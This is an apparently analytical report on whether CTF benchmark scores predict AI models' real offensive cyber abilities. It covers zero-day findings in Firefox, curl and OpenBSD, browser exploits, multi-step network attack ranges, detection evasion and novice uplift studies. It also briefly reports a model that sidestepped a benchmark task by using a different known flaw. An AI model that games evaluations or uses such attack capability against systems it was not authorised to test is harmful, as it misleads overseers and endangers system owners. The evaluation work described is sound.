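Here $x_i$ is model $i$'s CTF score, $y_i$ is its success rate on real flaws, $g_i$ is a measure of its general coding ability, and $e_i$ is the part of $y_i$ that the equation doesn't explain. If $b$ is close to zero, knowing a model's CTF score doesn't help predict its success on real flaws once we have its score on an ordinary coding test.

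The test would also need more models than any of these benchmarks has published results for. Lee and Brumley tested nine. If nine models produced a correlation of 0.7 between two tests, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.93. With 30 models, the range would be 0.45 to 0.85. Even that range is too narrow, because models from the same developer share training methods and aren't fully independent evidence.

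A study comparing CTF scores with results on real software would need models that range from weak to strong, and CTF challenges hard enough that the best models still fail some. Every model would need the same chance to show its ability, with working tools, enough budget and no refusals. The real systems should contain flaws that were unknown when the models finished training, and all the models should attempt those systems at about the same time. Researchers could then use a new model's CTF score alone to forecast how it will do on real software, and record that forecast before anyone tries it there.

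## Zero-days found in real software by successive models

Without a study of that kind, the best evidence is the record of previously unknown flaws that people have found with AI since 2024. Model developers wrote much of this record, and its entries differ in target, budget and definition of a vulnerability. An entry is most reliable when the software's maintainers have confirmed the flaw and rated its severity.

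Models found zero-days in real software before they were good at CTF challenges. In October 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. The developers fixed it the same day, before the flawed code reached an official release. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched open-source programs for planted flaws and patched them. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They combined language models with conventional bug-finding tools, so the result doesn't show how much the models contributed.

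### Claude Opus 4.6: many flaws, few exploits

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, it said the model had found more than 500 zero-days in open-source software. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that the model had Python, debuggers and fuzzers (tools that run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs) but no special instructions, and that people validated every finding. The Hacker News (2026) describes all the flaws as high-severity and names three of the affected programs: Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF.

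Two weeks later, Malcolm (2026) wrote to a security mailing list, in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, that none of the three flaws Anthropic had described seemed to have a CVE number. He wondered whether the maintainers thought the findings less significant than Anthropic did. A missing CVE is weak evidence of that, since maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. But without CVE numbers, outsiders had no easy way to check the figure of 500.

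The work on Firefox is much better documented. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, so Anthropic's researchers looked for a harder test. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) first asked Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox flaws. It did so well that they suspected some of the flaws were in its training data, so they switched to the current version of the browser.

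Claude reported its first flaw in Firefox after twenty minutes. Three researchers checked it and sent it to Mozilla, the browser's developer, with a patch Claude had written. By then Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked for all the findings in bulk, including crashes that might have nothing to do with security. Over two weeks, Claude went through nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. They contained 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these high-severity, a number equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

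Anthropic later wrote that all 112 reports were true positives. This fits the count of 22 vulnerabilities only if "true positive" means a genuine bug, whether or not an attacker could use it. Counting all 112 as security flaws would overstate the result about fivefold.

Ben Asher and colleagues then asked Opus 4.6 to turn the flaws into exploits. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two exploits, which worked only in a test set-up without the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences. The researchers concluded that the model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which favoured defenders, and predicted that this gap was unlikely to last very long. The gap lasted a month after they published this on 6 March.

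### Claude Mythos Preview: the exploits arrive

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 partners and some open-source developers, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the Firefox exploit test in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Opus 4.6 produced two. The exploits ran only in the browser's JavaScript engine, so they were just the first stage of an attack on a user's machine. In a separate case, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities into a browser exploit that also got past the sandboxes.

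A steady improvement can produce a jump like this when a task has many steps. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and all of them must work. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time succeeds in $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, of its attempts. At 93% per step, it succeeds in $0.93^{10}$, or about 48%. A forecast based on AISI's trend would have missed the change, because a time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows by only about a third in the two months between these models.

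Another of Anthropic's tests compared Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same targets. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about 1,000 open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused 250 to 275 crashes at levels 1 and 2, one at level 3, and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2 and a handful at higher levels, and it reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

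The scaffold was fairly simple. One copy of Claude ranked the files in a project by how likely each was to contain an interesting flaw. Other copies took one file each, starting with the most promising, and were asked in a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. A final copy read the reports and discarded flaws that were real but trivial. Carlini and colleagues say that almost all the discoveries involved no human work after the first prompt. Professional reviewers checked the most severe findings before Anthropic reported them. Glasswing partners built more elaborate tools, which map a codebase, divide it among agents and sort the results. Anthropic began offering these tools to customers in May. An organisation using Mythos Preview with only a prompt might do worse than the partners did.

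Three of the published examples show how much severity can vary:

- **OpenBSD**, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. It was the most serious flaw that a thousand runs found in OpenBSD.
- **FFmpeg**, a program that decodes video for many online services, had a flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. Anthropic thinks it would be hard to exploit.
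- **A virtual machine monitor**, which keeps one cloud customer's software away from another's, had a flaw in its handling of memory. Mythos Preview couldn't build a working exploit for it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. According to the update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and its team considered the rate of false reports better than that of human testers. The partners were well placed to judge the findings because they were examining their own code, but these are Anthropic's summaries of their results.

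### How many have maintainers patched?

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with a running count of the vulnerabilities it has disclosed in open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches are preserved in a mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026), and the later figures come from the dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
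| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The November figures cover all Claude models, so they don't separate out what Mythos Preview found. They show that maintainers have patched fewer than 2% of the candidates.

Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and judged 94.2% of them valid. They counted a flaw as valid even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. The percentage doesn't cover most of the reports that maintainers received, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 (63%) without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

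Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the low number of patches in the spring weird, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic said that maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, that it had only just started reporting, and that volunteers were overwhelmed, with some asking it to slow down. The explanation based on timing was much more convincing in May than in November, when 88% of the reported flaws still had no known patch. The main reason is probably a shortage of people to write patches, so the patch count reflects maintainers' available time more than whether the flaws are real.

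Anthropic publishes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which will let outsiders check later that it hasn't altered the details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, audited the ledger about five months into the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. He found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421, and the CVE totals didn't match either.

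He also counted 245 withdrawn findings, more than the number fixed, and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's rate of valid findings. I don't think this is a strong reason, because the withdrawals were 9% of the 2,736 entries and most of the other entries were still waiting for a fix. The comparison mainly reflects how slowly fixes arrive.

His finding about severity is more damaging. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. Earlier checks were more favorable to Claude. In April, Anthropic's contractors gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical and confirmed that 62.4% were that severe. The samples differ, so part of the decline could be due to chance or selection. Maintainers may also play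 down flaws in their own work, but they know which parts of a program an attacker can reach, and a model reading one file at a time may not.

### curl's one flaw

The best-known objection to the claims about Mythos Preview comes from Daniel Stenberg, the founder of curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices. Stenberg (2026) recalls in *curl up 2026 summary* that the first scan with Mythos found a single low-severity problem.

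Stenberg never used the model himself. Someone with access scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent him the report. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", and his team spent hours on them and accepted one. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

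Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools, including AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. He saw no sign that Mythos Preview found more advanced flaws than those tools had.

He also raised the main objection to his own argument, which is that the earlier tools had many more bugs to find, and easier ones. curl is also only one program, and it is unusually well tested. The scan provides no evidence about exploits, where Mythos Preview made its largest gains in other tests, but it is evidence against the idea that the newest model will find many serious flaws in any codebase.

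Stenberg thinks all modern models are good at finding flaws, and by late May he was struggling to keep up with what they found. curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, and the reports were better than ever before. His team had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record. He expected at least 60 CVEs over the year, compared with the 188 the project had published in almost three decades. Even so, no flaw found in curl since October 2023 has been rated above medium severity.

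Another AI bug-finding effort on curl had similar results. Stenberg said 41 of its 45 findings were real problems, but so minor that he wondered whether the project should keep taking part.

### Forescout's test of cheaper models

Restricting the newest model does less to keep attackers from finding zero-days if older and cheaper models also find them. The security company Forescout tested AI models in 2025 and again in 2026. The second round covered 50 models, including commercial, open-source and underground ones. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that 55% of the models tested in 2025 failed basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, all the models completed the research tasks and half could build a working exploit by themselves.

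Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, performed best. DeepSeek 3.2 could do basic tasks, and running all the test tasks on it cost less than $0.70. These tasks were presumably much easier than attacking a current browser, since half of this mixed group of models succeeded at exploitation, while Opus 4.6 produced only two crude Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts.

Forescout also found four zero-days in OpenNDS, software that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. Its researchers used single prompts, an open-source scaffold called RAPTOR and their own extensions. One flaw was in code the lab had already examined by hand. A Forescout vice-president said that widely available models exceed human capability, though he said they might not match Mythos. One missed flaw is weak evidence for that claim, and Forescout benefits from alarming results because it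 sells protection against such attacks. Outsiders can check the OpenNDS flaws more easily than Forescout's pass rates.

Anthropic agrees in its May update that many publicly available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities. It claims an advantage for Mythos Preview only in finding the most sophisticated ones and in exploiting them. Anthropic and Stenberg therefore disagree mostly about how large that advantage is on well-tested code.

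### OpenAI's evidence that Astra is Critical

OpenAI's best externally confirmed discovery came from a model it rated below Critical. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for approved security researchers. OpenAI used it to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine to get past its sandbox. OpenAI's researchers validated them, and Google fixed a high-severity flaw from this work as CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI also claims to have found more than 400 flaws in an operating system's kernel, three critical ones in a database and at least five in a mobile operating system. It hasn't named those products, so outsiders can't yet check these claims.

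Three weeks later, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, the model couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Both the public and private versions test whether a model can exploit known flaws, but while working on the private one, Astra also found two unreported flaws and used them in an exploit chain.

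In the test closest to the definition of Critical, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. Most AI-assisted research depends on that kind of steering, including the React discoveries made with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

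Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the normal defences. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

| Result | Who measured it | Position of outsiders in September 2026 |
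| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploits for 20 recent V8 flaws | OpenAI | No outside test |
| Two unknown flaws found during that test | OpenAI | OpenAI was reporting them to the maintainers |
| Browser compromised, including its sandbox | OpenAI | OpenAI had reported the flaws and withheld the product's name |
| Full control of a hardened operating system | OpenAI | OpenAI had reported the flaws and withheld the product's name |
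| Zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases | Irregular, for OpenAI | Irregular was reporting them to the maintainers |

Irregular's work supports the claim that Astra finds serious flaws. One flaw it found let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI's experts saw two. The difference may be due to test conditions, since Irregular tested without public internet access and OpenAI allowed web access and a large team of agents for more than a day. The two groups may also mean different things by "hardened".

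The definition of Critical requires exploits for "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI describes success on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also tested the models on 22 private challenges built on components like those in its own systems, nearly all with previously unknown flaws. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one, though OpenAI notes that it doesn't rely on those components alone for protection. The Critical designation therefore goes somewhat beyond what the published tests show. It is sensible to err in that direction when deciding on safeguards, but the evidence for what Astra can do to an arbitrary well-defended system is two impressive cases, neither of which the public can yet examine.

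### Why the counts are hard to compare

Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox during two weeks of work by Anthropic. The next model, Mythos Preview, found 271 in Mozilla's own testing, which drew on Mozilla's staff and knowledge of the code. Because the testing conditions differed, the twelvefold increase can't be attributed to the model alone. On the 7,000 entry points, where the effort was equal, Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6.

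Extra runs help find flaws, just as extra attempts help solve a CTF challenge. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, 100 runs will find it about 10% of the time and 1,000 runs about 63% of the time. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost nearly $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. An older model might have found the same flaw with the same total budget.

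The choice of target can matter even more. A mediocre model will find more flaws in a program that nobody has examined carefully than a very good model will find in curl. Earlier searches also leave fewer easy flaws to find. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 20 hard ones. An older model finds 90 of the easy ones, and the developers fix them. A newer model can find 95% of easy flaws and half of hard ones, so it would have found 105 in the original program. In the repaired version it finds about 20. Comparing 90 with 20 would wrongly suggest that the newer model is much worse.

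This could explain the curl result. It also makes the Firefox result more impressive, because Mythos Preview searched a browser that Opus 4.6 had already searched.

Several finders can also count the same flaw. VulnCheck (2026) describes one such flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE had found it and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Such duplicates don't add to the number of known flaws, but they are still evidence of skill if the model hadn't seen the fix.

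The risk of a false report depends on the kind of flaw. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors partly because a sanitizer can confirm them automatically. The curl report mistakenly described behaviour that the documentation says is intended as a security problem, and no tool can confirm that kind of claim.

### Did discovery rise with CTF scores?

| Date | Model or system | CTF scores | Results on real software |
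| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | Big Sleep | Best model in the original Cybench runs: 17.5% | One exploitable flaw in SQLite |
| February to March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | At or near 100% on 35 Cybench challenges | 22 flaws in Firefox and two crude exploits |
| April to May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The same on Cybench, 68.6% on AISI's expert tier | 271 flaws in Firefox and 181 exploits for earlier ones |
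| August 2026 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 96.7% for Sol, on which it is based | Two V8 flaws that could be combined |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Test retired as saturated | A hardened browser and operating system compromised |

Models began finding zero-days long before their CTF scores reached the ceiling. Big Sleep found its flaw when the best models still failed four out of five Cybench challenges, and the agents in the original CyberGym study found new flaws despite failing most of its tasks. A model that usually fails can still find a flaw because a search can run on thousands of files and needs only one success.

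The number of findings then grew as CTF scores rose. The best evidence comes from curl, a single program whose maintainers have judged reports by the same standards for years. Reports to curl roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025 and doubled again in 2026. Some of that growth must come from more people using AI to look for flaws, and no figures, from curl or elsewhere, can separate this from growth due to more skilled models.

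Reliable exploitation came last, after scores on the easier CTF tests had stopped improving. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were indistinguishable on Cybench, but the number of Firefox exploits rose from 2 with Opus 4.6 to 181 with Mythos Preview. A security team waiting for CTF scores to rise again before speeding up its patching would have seen almost no change on Cybench that spring.

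## Attacks on whole networks: what single challenges leave out

Capturing the flag completes Sealed Record, but an intruder who wanted the town's payroll would have barely started, because the payroll is on another machine and the archive's website is at best a way in. OpenAI described this limit when it wrote that CTF evaluations test only "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills".

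| Part of an attack | In Sealed Record | Against a real town hall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a target | The organisers name the website | The attacker looks for an organisation worth the trouble |
| Getting in | The organisers hand out an account | The attacker needs a stolen password, a deceived employee or an exposed flaw |
| Chaining steps across machines | One website, one flaw | Each machine gives the attacker only enough to reach the next |
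| Avoiding detection | Nobody reads the logs | Security software and staff look for unusual activity |
| Adapting to defenders | The website never changes | Staff can close an account or unplug a machine halfway through |

OpenAI also mentions inventing personas and working through messy real-world data and financial systems. Cyber ranges include some of what single challenges leave out, mainly chaining steps together.

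### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, in which an agent must steal data from a protected database inside a simulated company. The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which include exploring the network, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could get in from outside. The agent works in a simple scaffold with Kali Linux tools, and compaction lets it continue for up to 100 million tokens.

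AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. An earlier AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours, so these figures are only a rough guide. That paper also introduced a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system (the computers that run physical equipment).

| Model and date | Token limit | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
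| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 100 million | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 100 million | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
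| GLM-5.2 (open-weight), June 2026 | 100 million | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight), July 2026 | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models, as of July 2026 | 100 million | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The 10-million-token results come from the paper, and the Claude and GPT-5.5 results at 100 million tokens come from two posts by the AI Security Institute. The last three rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By the time of that assessment, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, which no model had done before April.

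Models took longer to make progress on Cooling Tower. In the original paper, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary office-network parts, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. In May, the AI Security Institute reported that the newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

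The average number of steps can make a model seem closer to a complete attack than it is. Suppose an agent has the same chance $s$ of completing each step and stops at its first failure. On average it completes

$$s + s^2 + \dots + s^{32}$$

steps, and it finishes the attack with probability $s^{32}$. An average of 16 steps would then mean finishing about 22% of the time, yet Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs. An average of 22 would mean finishing 46% of the time, and Mythos Preview managed 30%. For the strongest models, with an average of 28.5, the calculation gives 79%, compared with an actual rate of about 65%. With so few runs, each of these gaps could be luck. But they all point the same way, which suggests that the later steps are harder than the earlier ones.

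The human time estimates suggest the same. The best run in the original paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps accounted for only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours (43%). A person would need about 8 hours for the last ten steps, roughly three times as long per step.

### What more tokens buy

In the original paper, progress rose *log-linearly* with the token budget, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%, and there was no sign of a plateau. Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to about 16, which gives

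$$\text{steps} \approx 9.8 + 6.2 \log_{10}\left(\frac{T}{10 \text{ million}}\right)$$

for a budget of $T$ tokens. Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about two steps. The operator needs no extra skill to get this improvement, only more money. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6.

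But log-linear growth gets expensive quickly. If the trend continued beyond 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 would need about 38 billion tokens, costing around $32,000, to reach step 32. The real cost would probably be higher, since the later steps seem to be harder. Mythos Preview, released two months later, completed the range with no more than 100 million tokens per run. An attacker stuck halfway through this network would have done better to wait for Mythos Preview than to buy more tokens for Opus 4.6.

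Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, so even AISI's large budget may have understated what it could do.

### Strong on single tasks, weak on scenarios

Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry an attack through several stages. The model has to choose between options on partial evidence, keep track of what it has learned, and recover when an action fails.

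Irregular found that GPT-5.2-Codex, released in December 2025, completed none of the scenarios, although it succeeded on about 80% of attempts at single tasks in two of three areas. In one of those tasks, it found the flaw in an unfamiliar encryption scheme and wrote a program that recovered the protected text. Irregular concluded that the model knew the necessary techniques but couldn't reliably put them in order or change course. Irregular also noted that a different scaffold might have produced better results.

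| Model | Network attack, single tasks | Vulnerabilities, single tasks | Whole scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | 79% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 94% | 85% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 100% | 100% | 59% |

GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every scenario in February 2026, so OpenAI's models began completing them between February and July. A model first completed The Last Ones in the same period. By September, Irregular reported that Astra had completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

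Part of the gap arises because the risk of failure compounds with each stage, as it does in exploits that take many steps. A model that succeeds at each stage 80% of the time would finish a fifteen-stage attack only about 4% of the time, so a model with a CTF score of 80% could still be almost unable to complete a long attack.

Astra, however, failed 41% of its attempts at full scenarios, even though it scored 100% on both the network and vulnerability tasks. If a scenario were only a series of those tasks, it should have finished nearly every time. Some of the failures may come from evasion, where it succeeded only about half the time. The rest probably come from trouble with planning and recovering from mistakes, which a set of separate challenges hardly tests.

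### Zero Energy

AISI's first two ranges had no working defences, and each contained a route its builders had planted. In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and published the results in December 2026.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, its Windows accounts are split among three separately managed systems, one each for the main business, administration and research. The defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on individual machines. The agent has to recover a stored form of the research administrator's password that would give it control of the research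 systems. AISI gave the models this goal but no hints or internet access.

Most importantly, AISI didn't plant a route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports second-hand that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route. A solver therefore lacks one of the main advantages of a CTF challenge, knowing that a solution exists.

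| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The two models can't be ranked by reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty. GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly faster and cheaper, and its median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the token limit for The Last Ones.

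AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The forecast was wrong even though AISI had been raising its expectations all year, the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro reports. The models also behaved in ways AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools.

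The conditions of the test favoured the models in several ways:

- A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine, without first breaking into the machines that face outwards. They had no login credentials, but AISI said this amounted to starting from "a position of assumed compromise".
- No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded. The only active protection was automated software.
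- AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, because they didn't work well on simulated machines. Credential Guard makes stored credentials harder to steal, and the goal was to obtain a credential.
- The machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
- The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions.

The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment. It is unclear whether this made the test easier or harder, because a smaller network gives an agent less to search, but old equipment and careless users often let attackers in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* says Zero Energy may be more secure than many companies' real networks.

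Because of the misconfiguration, the runs are good evidence of what the Astra models can do once someone has got them inside the network, but almost no evidence that they could get in themselves. Starting inside wasn't enough on its own, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI plans to fix the fault and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

Zero Energy is also the best public test of the second route in OpenAI's definition of Critical, in which a model given only a broad goal devises new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The Astra models had only a goal and devised their own methods. But a network with missing patches, some protections off and nobody responding to attacks isn't fully hardened, so the results support OpenAI's classification but don't settle whether it is correct.

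### Staying unnoticed

In March 2026, the NCSC observed that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which describes an open set of ranges, likewise reported in June that agents left warning signs, even though they could alter their attacks to get past the defences on a single machine. The agents also missed less visible ways in, struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in, and varied a lot from one run to the next.

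These observations may underestimate how quiet an agent could be, because The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off an alarm. A person whose only goal was to reach the database would probably set off alarms too. However, Irregular tests evasion directly, and its evasion scores have stayed at around half while other skills improved.

Zero Energy had software that could block an attack, but nobody was watching for one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to disconnect a machine or close an account. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, short enough to finish overnight. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks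 on their own, given the security practices the NCSC often sees.

### RAND's two studies

Even if a model can attack a network, an unskilled person may not be able to get it to do so. The research organisation RAND studied whether unskilled people can, using the same CTF challenges in two very different experiments. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

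| | Earlier study | Later study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Leading chatbots of August 2025 | Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6, as of April 2026 |
| Who did the work | Novices and technical users, with advice from the chatbot | The agent |
| Human role | Understand the advice, run commands, decide what to try next | Write a simple prompt and deal with stuck processes |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
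| Result | No statistically significant benefit from AI, and almost no success on the harder challenges | Every challenge solved, for under $20 in total |

Participants in the earlier study, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity, rarely solved the harder challenges even with AI. The study could still have missed a small benefit from AI.

RAND's results can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of turning a chatbot into an agent, because both changed between the two studies. The later study's models were about eight months newer, and they could run commands themselves instead of giving advice to a person. The measure also changed, from how much AI improved people's performance to what an agent could do with hardly any human help.

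Other evidence suggests that the person using the chatbot was a large part of the bottleneck. In the live contests of 2025, GPT-5 placed near the top tenth, but Reworr and colleagues ran its solutions for it, which a novice may not know how to do. A chatbot of that period could therefore solve hard challenges with help from someone who could run its solutions, whereas an agent can run its own. Someone still has to install the agent, but a chatbot can explain how.

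In the later study, Sperisen and colleagues saw a model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. At least one of the study's times and costs therefore came from a partly solved challenge. Real attackers could benefit in the same way from a system that its owner hadn't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems already, or will be able to very soon. That seems reasonable for unmonitored systems with known flaws, which are much like CTF challenges. The conclusion is less useful for judging whether a novice could direct an attack on a whole network. The studies did not test that or how defenders would respond, and AI may be helping defenders too.

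### Did CTF scores anticipate the range results?

Scores on single tasks gave some warning that models would complete whole attacks. GPT-5.2-Codex was solving about four-fifths of Irregular's single tasks in two areas in December 2025, and Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones four months later. Nobody could have predicted that timing from the December scores alone.

For some models, CTF scores also gave the same ranking as range results. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both scored about 70% on AISI's expert tier, and GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. But the two models were far apart at building browser exploits, so for this pair CTF scores predicted range results better than they predicted exploit development.

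Scores on single challenges were a worse predictor of progress through a network for open-weight models. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it fell below the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at all four difficulty levels, but stalled around step 11 of the range, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. AISI can't tell from the number of steps whether such a model lacks the skill for a particular step or loses track during a long task.

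CTF scores did not usefully predict the jump in performance on the Zero Energy range. GPT-5.6 Sol had already saturated OpenAI's hardest CTF set, but it failed every run on the range, while Astra completed them all.

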